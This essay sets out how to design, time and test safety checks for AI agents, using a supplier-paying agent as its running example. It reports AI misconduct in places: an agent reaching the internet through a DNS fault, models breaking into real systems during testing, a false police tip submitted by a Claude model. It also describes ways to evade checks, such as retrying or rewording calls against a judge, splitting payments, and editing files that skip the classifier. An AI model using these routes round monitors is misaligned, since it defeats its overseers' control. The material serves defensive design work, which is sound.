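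Testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 that auto mode had allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943, so adding the human check to auto mode would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Repetition seems to be part of the reason. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic also reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People evidently examine some requests, so they may give more attention to a few questions about substantial decisions than to hundreds about single commands.

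The study has important limits. The testers worked in an environment built for the experiment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer with access to a company's database. Each session contained one planted command, chosen to be plainly dangerous, whereas auto mode does much worse when the danger lies in what the user left unsaid. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in these sessions. It also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells auto mode. The gap between the classifier and the testers is too large for these limits to explain easily. But the testers were clicking through prompts, so the result is little evidence of how the classifier would compare with a specialist who has set aside time to review one change.

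Anthropic's evidence from real use points the same way but is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The harm was also graded by a model.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes switching out of auto mode when working on live systems and checking each call by hand.

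The cost rule shows how good such a reviewer has to be. Let a be the cost of asking and h the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches. If the reviewer approves every harmless action, asking costs a + p × (1 − h) × C_miss on average. For the command with a 0.03 probability of harm, a miss costing 5,000 and a question costing 1:

- Allowing it costs 150.
- Asking a reviewer who catches 13.6% costs about 131.
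- Blocking it costs about 5.

Asking a reviewer has a lower expected loss than blocking only if the reviewer catches more than about 97% of harmful commands. A careful specialist might manage that, but a tired user on the fiftieth prompt won't. When no good reviewer is available, it is better to block the action and have the agent look for a safer way.

### Fixed rules and model judges

Many conditions need neither a score nor a person. A fixed rule that compares the day's total with 10 credits always gives the same answer for the same facts, but a model judge may not. Google's Sehrawat, whom Pogorelec quotes, gives this as a reason to review the verdicts of Google's semantic policies in dry-run mode before enforcing them. Google has also published a method for auditing models that grade other models' output. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that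 such judges can favour longer answers, give too much weight to grammar and formatting, and change their verdict when the options appear in a different order. A judge of tool calls has a different task, but it probably shares at least some of these weaknesses.

Variation in a judge's verdicts matters most when an agent can try again, because repeating a blocked call may work against a judge but not against a fixed rule. Suppose a judge wrongly allows a forbidden call 1% of the time, independently on each attempt. An agent that tries 20 times gets through with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Stopping the agent after three blocks in a row reduces this to about 3%, unless the agent resets the count by making harmless calls between attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, but an agent can also reword the call each time.

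Google Cloud advises administrators to give its judge specific numbers, because a language model handles "$50 limit" better than "reasonable". One of its example policies allows cloud servers only in two named regions, forbids two types of machine and limits each server to 72 hours. The advice is sound for policies that a judge will apply, but the clearer a rule is, the less reason there is to use a judge. Ordinary code could check every part of that example policy and get the same result every time.

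Judges are useful where the condition depends on meaning. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* gives an example in which a user asks for a calendar summary and the agent proposes sending an email. Fixed rules can also be too literal. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company that Vorwerck interviewed, forbid the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes, in their settings and leave other commands to auto mode's classifier. The rules always stop the commands they name, and the classifier may recognise a deletion the agent has written another way.

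For the paying agent, the work could be divided like this:

| Question | Who or what answers it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Would the day's total exceed 10 credits? | A fixed rule | The ledger holds the answer |
| Is the account on the supplier list? | A fixed rule | The list holds the answer |
| Did the user ask to pay this invoice? | A model judge | The answer depends on what the request means |
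| Did an attacker plant the request? | A detector with a threshold | Only an estimate is possible |
| Should the team accept a new supplier? | A person with time to check | It happens rarely, and a mistake affects every later payment |

Every check a payment must pass adds wrong blocks. If the judge and the detector each block 2% of good payments, and never the same ones, together they block 4% of good payments. The team should include that when it works out what a wrong block costs.

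## When the check runs and what happens if it fails

A fixed rule can return a result in less than a millisecond, but a language model detector may take longer than the payment it checks. The team therefore has to decide whether to hold the payment until the result arrives, and what the enforcement point should do if no result arrives.

### Four timings

Suppose a payment takes 300 milliseconds and the check takes 700. Both figures are invented, and the timeline excludes the time the model takes to write each call.

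```
Time          0        300         700      1,000 ms
Before        [------ check ------][- pay -]
Alongside     [- pay -]
              [------ check ------]
Held          [------ check ------][- pay -]
              [------ agent works on ------]
Afterwards    [- pay -][------ check ------]
```

In the third arrangement, the software holds the payment while the agent works on something else. The check can start later than the timeline shows, as long as it finishes before the software sends the payment to the bank.

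| Timing | Delay for the agent | Harm still possible when the check correctly says deny |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 700 ms | None |
| Alongside | 400 ms if the agent waits for the verdict, otherwise none | The whole payment, and anything else the agent starts before the verdict |
| Held until irreversible | None, unless the agent needs the bank's answer | None at the bank, but the agent may have planned around a payment that never happened |
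| Afterwards | None | Everything that the team can't reverse |

Running the check alongside the payment saves 300 milliseconds, but the check can't stop the payment because its result arrives 400 milliseconds after the money has gone.

Overlapping the check with the model's thinking is much safer. If the model takes a second to write its first tool call, a 700-millisecond check of the user's request can run during that second and add no delay, as long as no tool runs before the verdict. This doesn't work for a check on the call itself, because the call doesn't exist until the model has written it.

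### Parallel and blocking guardrails

By default, input guardrails in OpenAI's Agents SDK check the user's request while the agent runs. OpenAI warns that the model may have run tools before a guardrail triggers.

This surprised some users. rach (2025) proposed a change that would make the agent wait for the guardrail. An OpenAI maintainer closed the proposal on 1 April 2025, saying that developers could run the check first in their own code and start the agent only if it passed. When asked why the agent starts early, the maintainer said that this reduces latency, because the agent has already made progress if the guardrail passes. Another user later reported that tools still ran after a guardrail had raised its error.

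The SDK now has a `runInParallel` setting for this. When a developer sets it to false, the guardrail finishes before the model starts, so a blocked request costs nothing and runs no tools. OpenAI recommends this blocking mode when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel mode when speed matters more.

Guardrails run in parallel mode unless the developer changes the setting, which some developers may not know about. This default is reasonable for a chatbot, where a failed check usually wastes a few tokens, but poor for an agent that pays suppliers, because the agent could send a payment before the check finishes. A tool guardrail that checks a call's arguments avoids this problem because it runs before the function it wraps. A tool guardrail can also check the function's result, but only after the function has run.

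According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, its separate Guardrails library runs "preflight" checks before the call to the model, "input" checks in parallel with the call, and "output" checks on what the model has written. Only a preflight check finishes before the model starts, though a developer could easily assume that an input check does too.

### Streamed replies

When an application streams the model's reply, a check on the whole reply can't finish until the last piece arrives, and by then the user has read the rest. Google's semantic judge doesn't support streaming, so a team that relies on it has to turn streaming off.

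Tool calls are easier to protect than text because an incomplete tool call has no effect. The software can show text as it arrives while collecting the pieces of the call, then check the call once it is complete. OpenAI's approval mechanism works with streaming for a similar reason. If a streamed run pauses for approval, OpenAI tells developers to let the stream finish, resolve the approvals and then resume the run from its saved state.

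### Why waiting can help

A check that runs before an action has the least evidence to work with. Suppose an agent is setting up a code project, and a web page tells it to install a *hook*, a script that runs whenever someone commits a new version of the code. Blocking all hooks would break ordinary work, because many projects use them for good reasons, but the effects of this particular hook become clear only when it runs.

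In 2000 Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only stop a program is limited to enforcing *safety properties*, which are rules whose violations each happen at a definite point and can't be put right by anything the program does afterward. Jay Ligatti and colleagues later showed that *edit automata*, monitors that can also withhold an action and release it later, can enforce more rules.

For example, a team requires every payment to have a matching entry in its ledger, and the agent pays first and writes the entry second. Let P be the set of acceptable runs. Then:

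- (pay, record) is in P
- (pay) is not in P

A monitor that can only stop the agent has to allow or block the payment before the agent writes the entry. If it allows the payment, the agent may never write the entry, and if it stops the agent, it may block a run that would have become acceptable. Such a monitor can enforce P without blocking acceptable runs only if every beginning of an acceptable run is also acceptable, which isn't the case here. A monitor that can withhold actions holds the payment until the agent writes the entry and then releases both, so no payment goes out without an entry.

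The agent has to be able to continue without the result of the withheld action, though. If it needs the bank's reference number to write the ledger entry, the monitor and the agent will wait for each other forever.

### Kairos

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, apply this idea to agents. Their monitor, Kairos, works like this:

1. The agent runs in a small virtual machine. Its changes to the project's files and its network requests can leave only through the monitor, which runs outside the machine.
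2. A written policy sorts these effects. It refuses any that a rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that steer it, such as the recipient, come from trusted sources and the data may go to that destination. It defers the rest.
3. The monitor saves a deferred file change in a copy that only the agent can use. It holds back a deferred request that would change something elsewhere, and gives the agent a stand-in reply. If a deferred request fetches information, the agent needs the real answer, so the monitor gets a decision before sending it.
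4. Before a held effect would become irreversible, an *oracle* (a language model or a person) reads the user's task and the record of what the agent has done. It then releases or refuses the effect.
5. After a refusal, the monitor discards the held changes and tells the agent that they didn't happen.

In the hook example, the monitor holds the new file and the agent carries on. When the agent commits its code, the hook runs inside the virtual machine and tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks that request, which gives the oracle good evidence for discarding the hook too. Tether also runs commands on a temporary file layer, but it decides at the end of each command, while Kairos can hold a change through later commands.

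A payment becomes irreversible when the request goes to the bank. Kairos could hold the payment while the agent files the invoice, but the team would have to reserve the amount in the ledger, because the day's total can change during the wait.

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as both agent and oracle. They compared it with Progent, in which a language model writes a policy for tool calls from the user's task, and CaMeL, which turns the task into a fixed program before it reads anything untrusted:

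| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |
| Kairos, refusing everything it would defer | About the same as Kairos | 42.7% |

Kairos also adds fairly little overhead. In runs without an attack, the policy released 83% of effects without calling a model. The oracle increased token use by 17.7% in those runs and by 33.6% under attack. The monitor added about 1.9 milliseconds to a file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to a network request.

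It did less well on AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks in which the agent discovers what to do as it goes. Attack success was 1.7%, compared with a published 37.8% for an undefended agent, but it completed only 37.1% of tasks under attack, compared with 55.5%. Hempel and colleagues attribute the loss to held effects that later steps depended on. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usefulness, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. On a third benchmark, an attacker who rewrote each injection over six rounds succeeded in 8.8% of cases. Those attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, because the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's.

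These results are good evidence for the whole system but weak evidence for waiting. The strict version in the last row of the table switched off both holding and the oracle, so an oracle that judged every effect immediately might have recovered much of the lost usefulness. None of the benchmarks builds an attack from steps that each look legitimate, which is the kind of attack where waiting should help most. The benchmarks also simulate their tools, so the researchers connected Kairos through an adapter instead of running the agents in the virtual machine. Still, the theoretical argument for holding effects is sound, and the delay per operation is small enough that the idea deserves a more direct test.

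### Leaving the check until afterwards

Auto mode in Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the project without a classifier check. Anthropic reasons that the user can review these edits later through version control, and that routine coding shouldn't have to wait for a classifier.

Checking an action after it has happened is sensible for an edit that sits in a file until someone looks at it. It is less safe if a server automatically runs whatever is in the folder, since the edit may take effect before any review. A later check is a bad fit for a bank transfer because the team may not be able to get the money back.

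### When no verdict arrives

A check can take too long, stop with an error, or return an answer the software can't read. The enforcement point then either lets the action proceed (*failing open*) or stops it (*failing closed*).

According to its November 2025 documentation, OpenAI's Guardrails library fails open by default. If a guardrail can't run, for instance because the settings name a model that doesn't exist, the library returns `tripwire_triggered=False` and continues. It returns the same value when a guardrail runs and finds no problem, so the rest of the program can't distinguish a request that passed the check from one that was never checked. A misspelt model name could therefore disable a check for every request without raising an error.

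OpenAI calls continuing when a guardrail can't run "fail-safe mode", which is confusing because Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults requires the opposite. The alternative, "fail-secure mode", raises an error. A team should choose fail-secure mode explicitly, since a default can change between versions, and make sure its own code doesn't catch the error and carry on.

Kairos fails closed: it treats a failed call to the oracle or an unreadable answer as a refusal. OpenAI similarly advises developers of cybersecurity agents to stop the action if the review times out or becomes unavailable.

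The cost rule for thresholds can help with the choice between failing open, which allows every action, and failing closed, which blocks every action. There is no score while the check is down, so p has to be the share of harmful actions among those that arrive during that time. The coding team's costs are 5,000 credits for a miss and 5 for a wrong block. If 50 in 10,000 actions are harmful, failing open costs 25 credits per action on average and failing closed costs about 5.

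The payment team gets the opposite answer. Paying a fraudulent invoice costs it 4 credits, and delaying a legitimate payment costs 1. If 1 in 100 invoices is fraudulent, failing open costs an average of 0.04 credits per payment and failing closed costs 0.99. This assumes that the detector fails equally often on fraudulent and legitimate invoices. An attacker who learns that it times out on very long documents can send one as an invoice, and then most of the unchecked payments may be fraudulent. Once the fraudulent share of unchecked payments, p, exceeds the team's threshold of 0.2, failing closed costs less.

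The team can avoid most of this dilemma because a payment that waits ten minutes is rarely late. The software can hold the payment, try the detector again, and ask a person if the detector is still down near the due date. The software should ignore any verdict that arrives after it has given up on that attempt, or an old "allow" could release a payment it has already refused. If the ledger is down, the check should always fail closed, because nobody can tell whether the payment is within the limit.

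Stopping can do damage when the agent is halfway through a job. If the check fails after the agent has shut down an old server but before it has started the new one, failing closed leaves the team with neither server running. It is better to check the whole sequence before the first step and to give the agent a safe way to undo the steps it has taken.

### What the agent does after a denial

When auto mode blocks an action, it instructs the agent to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. Anthropic explains that ending the session at every block would make long tasks impractical. To catch an agent that keeps trying to do something its user wouldn't want, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If it is running without a user interface, it ends the process because there is nobody to ask.

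The wording of the refusal can also help the agent recover. Kairos sends the agent a notice that lists which effects didn't happen and states that the rest of the user's request still stands. Under the AgentDojo attacks, agents using Kairos completed 69.5% of users' tasks, compared with 59.8% for undefended agents. Hempel and colleagues attribute part of this gain to the notice, because an agent that follows an injected instruction often abandons the user's request.

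A detailed reason can also show the agent how to avoid the rule. If it learns that payments above 3 credits need approval, it may split the 4 credits for the printer into two payments of 2. The team can prevent this by applying the rule to the total paid on each invoice.

Whether the agent may continue should depend on the reason for the denial. A payment over the daily limit is probably an honest mistake, so the agent can carry on with other work. A payment to an unknown account, proposed just after the agent read a suspicious invoice, suggests somebody else is directing the agent, so it makes more sense to end the run. By default, OpenAI's Guardrails library blocks the offending tool call and lets the agent explain the problem to the user, but one setting makes it halt instead.

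### Emergency stops

A team also needs a way to stop an agent whose harmful actions have already passed the checks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards for its most capable models, from training to public release, including a central system that can stop research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system halts a model's output "within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene".

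The stop takes effect when the job next asks for model output. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. At the next request, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission to continue, and refuses the request if Control Room has revoked that permission. A cache of earlier permissions can delay the stop by up to 35 seconds, and OpenAI is working to make it immediate.

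日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) points out that the stop works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function, because it acts on the service that runs the models. It also fails closed, so if Control Room breaks down or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the frontier research jobs get no more output until it recovers. An outage can therefore halt all of that research at once, which OpenAI evidently accepts.

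The 35 seconds cover only one part of the response. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the targets that applied in August to the steps before a stop:

| Stage | Time | Within the 35 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| The monitoring system notices the behaviour | No stated limit | No |
| It alerts the staff | Target of 30 minutes | No |
| The staff try to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise pause the job | 30 minutes | No |
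| Control Room receives the order, and the model's output stops | Up to 35 seconds | Yes |
| Programs that the model has already started come to an end | Depends on the program | No |

Under these targets, an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the order to stop. It took longer in a case on 20 September, when an agent in training found a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began to investigate 3 minutes later, but the job stopped only after 2.5 hours. A faster stop mechanism would have made almost no difference to the delay.

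Automating the decision would save much more time. Depending on the risk, OpenAI's monitoring system can now pause a job itself, and the company says that a job stops automatically if the system detects that a model has reached the internet. But a false alarm can then interrupt a job before anyone has reviewed it. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimated in August at roughly 20% of what the monitored models used.

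Even if a stop takes effect in 35 seconds, an agent that makes a tool call every two seconds can make 17 more calls first. OpenAI has run 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem, and at the same rate a group of that size could make about 170,000 calls.

Cutting off the model's output also can't recall a payment that has already reached the bank, or stop a script that is working through a list of payments. The payment team's emergency procedure should therefore start with freezing the account. Until someone does that, the bank's daily cap limits what the agent can spend.

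## Splitting detection and enforcement between organisations

A security firm that scores invoices for hundreds of customers might recognise a forgery before the team or the bank does, but it can't stop the payment, and only the bank can freeze the account. Commercial products already allow detection and enforcement to be split this way. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* describes a gateway that enforces authorization decisions, which a customer can delegate to another company's system.

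### Who owns what

Surapani and colleagues rank the participants by authority: the human user first, then the company that deploys the agent, the main agent, its subagents and finally the tools. This ranking helps trace who delegated what to whom, but it does not show who owns each component. The model provider and the cloud platform have no level of their own, though either may run the detector. It also leaves out a stranger harmed by the agent, since that person has not delegated anything.

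| Party | What it knows | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The conversation, and similar attacks on other customers | The model's output |
| Cloud platform | The traffic through its gateway | Connections through its gateway |
| Deploying company (the paying team) | The user's request, the ledger and the supplier list | The agent, and its access to the account |
| Tool operator (the bank) | Every payment from the account, and fraud reports about the payee | The payment |
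| Affected outsider (a printer whose name a fraudster used) | The effect on itself | Usually nothing |

Suppose a team receives a forged invoice that appears to come from its printing company. The model provider might know that forty customers received the same text this week. The bank might know that the payee opened the account on Monday, and the team might know that the printing company has always used a different account. Together these facts would show that the invoice is forged, but no party has all of them.

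Sending an invoice to an outside detector discloses it, which complicates pooling. Zhou and Zhang argue that an agent's work needs a separate authorization at each trust boundary. Permission to read a document doesn't include permission to send it to a hosted service. The team may therefore have to remove names and account numbers first, which gives the detector less information.

The parties also lose different amounts from the same mistake. The team's own threshold is 0.2, from costs of 1 credit for a late payment and 4 for a fraudulent one. Now suppose a platform does the blocking. It bears the full cost of a wrong block, through complaints and lost business, but only a share λ of the cost of a missed fraud. The threshold that suits the platform is:

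- τ = C_block / (C_block + λ × C_miss)

If λ is 1/4, the threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. The platform would then release a payment with a 0.4 chance of fraud, at an average loss of 1.6 credits, when blocking it would cost an average of only 0.6. If λ is zero, the platform gains nothing by blocking. The detector's vendor can have the opposite bias, and neither company has to be careless or dishonest for these biases to arise. If the vendor's contract penalises misses but not wrong blocks, the vendor does best by flagging almost everything.

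### Certificate revocation

The web has relied on this kind of split for decades. A secure website presents a *certificate*, in which a certificate authority confirms that a public key belongs to the site's domain. Anyone who steals the matching private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires. The authority can *revoke* the certificate once it learns of the theft, but only the browser can refuse the connection.

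Browsers first downloaded lists of revoked certificates. Later, many used the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the browser asks the certificate authority about one certificate and receives a signed answer of good, revoked or unknown. When no answer came, browsers usually accepted the certificate.

Browser makers had good reasons to let a connection continue when the browser couldn't complete a revocation check. Otherwise, an outage at one certificate authority would have made thousands of working sites unreachable, and users would have blamed the browser and tried another. Hotel networks often block all other traffic until the guest signs in, sometimes on a secure page whose certificate the browser then can't check, so those guests couldn't have signed in. Successful checks also caused delays. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, reported in 2012 that they took about 300 milliseconds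 at the median and nearly a second on average.

But a thief who can redirect the victim's connection to a fake site can usually block the OCSP request as well. The check therefore worked except during an attack, and Langley compared it to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The requests also revealed to the authority which sites people visited. Chrome stopped making most of them in 2012, and Google began sending browsers a short list of the most urgent revocations instead.

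Sometimes the certificate authority kept a breach secret. DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, discovered in July 2011 that intruders had issued false certificates. It revoked those it found but didn't warn the browser makers. Attackers used one it had missed to impersonate Google until late August. The security firm Fox-IT traced around 300,000 affected internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. Browser makers then stopped accepting any DigiNotar certificates, and the company went bankrupt.

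The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, now gives an authority 24 hours to revoke a certificate after it learns that someone has stolen the key. The same deadline applies to some faults in how an authority checked who controls a domain. In July 2024 the certificate authority DigiCert found that such a fault affected more than 83,000 of its certificates. The customers who would suffer from the revocation had not agreed to the deadline. Some, including operators of critical infrastructure, couldn't replace their certificates in a day, and one obtained a court order against the revocation. DigiCert gave the hardest cases several more days.

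The field has since moved towards certificates that expire before revocation matters much. The Forum made OCSP optional in 2024, and Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, closed its service in August 2025, after handling about 340 billion requests a month at the peak. The Forum also agreed in April 2025 to shorten the maximum lifetime of a certificate in steps:

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Average time left if a theft happens at a random moment |
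|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 398 days | 199 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | About 24 days |

Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last about six days and contain no revocation details. Expiry doesn't depend on a message that an attacker could block. Firefox has also improved revocation checking by downloading a compressed record of revoked certificates in advance, at about 300 kilobytes a day, so it doesn't have to contact anyone when the user opens a site.

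The payment team could copy both ideas. It could require the security firm to clear each supplier account for 24 hours at a time and renew the clearance every 6 hours, rather than relying only on the firm to report bad accounts. An outage of up to 18 hours would then not block any payments. If the firm learned that an account was fraudulent, it would stop renewing the clearance, and payments would end within a day even if its warning never arrived. A large payment could still go out in that time, so the team needs the warning too.

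### Security events between companies

RFC 8417, published in 2018, defines a standard message called the *Security Event Token* (SET), in which one company reports an event concerning, for example, a user or an account. A SET names its issuer and contains the time of issue, a unique identifier and a description of the event. It can also include the intended recipient and the time of the event, so the recipient can work out how long the sender took to report it.

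In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, finalised the *Shared Signals Framework*, which specifies how to deliver these tokens. A receiver sets up a stream with a sender and requests the event types it wants. The accompanying *Continuous Access Evaluation Profile* defines events such as a revoked session, a changed credential or a new risk level.

Suppose a company that manages logins discovers that a thief has the agent's credentials. The payment platform accepted the agent's login this morning and won't check again until tonight, so the login company sends it a "session revoked" event. Before relying on the event, the platform should:

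1. Check the signature with a key from the sender's published configuration, and confirm that it has a stream with this sender.
2. Confirm that the token names the platform as its audience. Otherwise someone could forward a token meant for another company.
3. Check the token's declared type, so that a login token can't pass for a security event.
4. Look up the identifier, in case this is a repeat delivery.
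5. Match the subject to an account on its own system.

A SET resembles the signed authorisation record in format, but its effect is quite different. It states a fact from the issuer's point of view, and RFC 8417 leaves the response to the receiver. The platform can end the session, lower the agent's limit or do nothing. Under RFC 8935, the standard for delivering SETs over the web, the platform's acknowledgement covers only whether the token arrived and passed validation. Any duty to act has to come from a contract or a law.

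Here too, a lack of events can mean either that there is nothing bad to report or that the stream is broken. The framework lets a receiver request a test event, and a team that depends on the stream should do this regularly.

These standards grew out of managing human logins, and none of the profile's events describes a proposed tool call. The OpenID Foundation has suggested using shared signals to withdraw agents' access, but agent platforms still mostly rely on their own controls. Google Cloud's list of governance components, for example, includes no stream of security events from other companies. A team could build the connection itself, with a small service that cancels the agent's credentials when a "session revoked" event arrives.

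### The false tip in Philadelphia

The party that needs a warning may have no relationship with the company that runs the agent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. One of the sites belonged to the Philadelphia police. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the dates:

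| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | A Claude model submits a false tip about an unsolved murder | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers the tip | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic informs the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The police called the delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable". The delay did little damage because the tip went to spam and never reached the homicide investigators. Officials did not explain why the tip went to spam.

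Detection took 72 of the 81 days. A promise to tell the victim within 24 hours of discovery would have cut the total to 73 days. An agreement about notice therefore also needs to set how often the agent's owner reviews what it has done. In this case the police had no agreement with Anthropic.

### The Paris Call

A month later, governments and AI companies promised to improve this kind of reporting. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the French presidency released on 9 November, lists incident reporting among the areas that urgently need "tangible and immediate results". According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the leaders of nine countries and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed it.

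The signatories of the Paris Call commit themselves to information sharing, reporting and early warning, but the detailed wording is weaker. They "recognize the value" of sharing "timely information" about serious cyber and AI control incidents, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They don't specify how many hours or days count as "timely", and they don't define "serious". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacks teeth.

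This text probably would not have brought the Philadelphia police an earlier warning. A single false tip in a spam folder may not count as serious, and "timely" sets no limit on how long a company may take to discover an incident. The Call describes sharing between companies and governments, among governments, and among AI companies. The police are part of government, but a printing firm whose name appears on a forged invoice would not be covered.

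Developers also promise to be able to shut down model operations "within their control". This commitment is firmer, but it does not cover operations that other organisations control.

### What an agreement should settle

Two companies that divide a safety check between them need to put their duties in writing. For the payment team, where a security firm scores invoices and a platform blocks payments, the terms might look like this, with example figures.

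| Subject | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Thresholds | The team sets them, because it bears most of the loss. The platform may be stricter but not more lenient. |
| Model changes | The firm gives 30 days' notice and keeps the old version running meanwhile, so that the team can recalibrate. |
| Response time | The firm reviews new evidence every hour and reports a bad account within 10 minutes of finding it. The platform blocks the account within 5 minutes of receiving the report. |
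| Logs | Each company records the same identifier for a payment and keeps its records for a year. The team can read both sets. |
| Outage | The platform holds payments that have no valid clearance and asks the team about any that are nearly due. |
| Missed action | The firm pays if it didn't send a report that it owed. The platform pays if it received a valid report and released the payment anyway. |

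The response time has three parts, each covering a different delay. Under these terms, the longest time from new evidence to a block is 60 + 10 + 5 = 75 minutes.

When something goes wrong, the team needs the firm's records of the score and the platform's records of what went out to decide which company was at fault. Nobody can match the two sets of records without a shared identifier.

British rules on bank fraud show how liability can change behaviour. Since October 2024, a bank has usually had to reimburse a consumer who is tricked into sending a transfer to a fraudster, up to £85,000, and it can recover half from the receiving bank. The sending bank can stop the payment, while the receiving bank is better placed to notice that one of its accounts belongs to a fraudster, so the rules give both a direct financial reason to act. In the formula above, this raises λ for each bank from near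 zero to about a half. An equal split is crude, because one bank may have done everything right, but it means the victim doesn't have to prove which bank failed.

Outsiders can't negotiate any of these terms. The agreement should at least specify which company will contact them after an incident and provide an address where they can report one.

### One owner or several

An organisation that handles both detection and enforcement avoids most of this paperwork. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Because Anthropic handles both steps, no other company has to receive the warning, decide whether to trust it and choose a response.

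Shared responsibility can also leave a gap that each side expects the other to cover. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left an evaluation environment connected to the internet. The models, which had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, broke into real systems.

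The argument for independence is that an owner has less reason to search for its own failures and may search in the wrong place. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from these tests and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff noticed them in August while collecting material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

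The fourth incident suggests that preparing records for an outsider can expose gaps in an internal search. It isn't evidence that outsiders are better at detection, because METR didn't discover it. The Paris Call also supports outside evaluation, but developers promise to assist it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable room to decline.

For most teams it makes sense to give one organisation both the detector and the power to block, because speed matters most while an action is pending. Independence matters more when reviewing the logs later, so it makes sense to give a different organisation access to them. The exception is a simple limit such as the bank's daily cap, which gives the team a second, independent check with almost no coordination.

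## Testing the whole path from signal to action

If a vendor's detector catches 90% of fraudulent payments in tests, the team using it can't conclude that its own system will stop 90% of them. Payments that take an unchecked route never reach the detector, and a correct verdict does nothing if it arrives too late or the enforcement point fails to apply it.

### Four conditions for stopping an action

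The system stops a dangerous action only if four conditions hold in turn. Each has a probability, which assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

- r: the action reaches the check
- v: the verdict is right
- t: the verdict arrives in time
- e: the enforcement point carries it out

The chance of stopping the action is r × v × t × e. With assumed values of 0.98, 0.90, 0.99 and 0.99, it is about 0.86. Out of 1,000 dangerous payments, 20 bypass the check, the detector misses 98, the verdict comes too late for about 9, and enforcement fails for another 9. Even with a perfect detector, about 40 would get through. If the check fails closed, a late verdict only delays the payment, so t no longer matters for safety.

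Reach can matter far more than in this example. In the stress test of auto mode by Ji and colleagues, 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. The miss rates of 81.0% overall and 70.3% for reviewed actions imply that r was about (1 − 0.810) / (1 − 0.703) = 0.64, so even a perfect classifier would have missed about a third of the actions that should have been blocked. The miss rate was highest in cleanup tasks, at 92.9%, because agents edited files directly when the usual command-line tool was unavailable.

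These probabilities have to be measured on dangerous actions, not on all traffic. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (Xu, 2026) studied automated checks on interactive programs built by an AI agent. The software skipped some checks when it classified a program as unsafe to probe, which happened for 144 of 895 broken programs and 1 of 972 acceptable ones. As a result, r was 0.92 over all the programs but 0.84 for the broken ones. The software also recorded each skip as a pass, so the problem was not visible in the log.

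### An acceptance test for the paying agent

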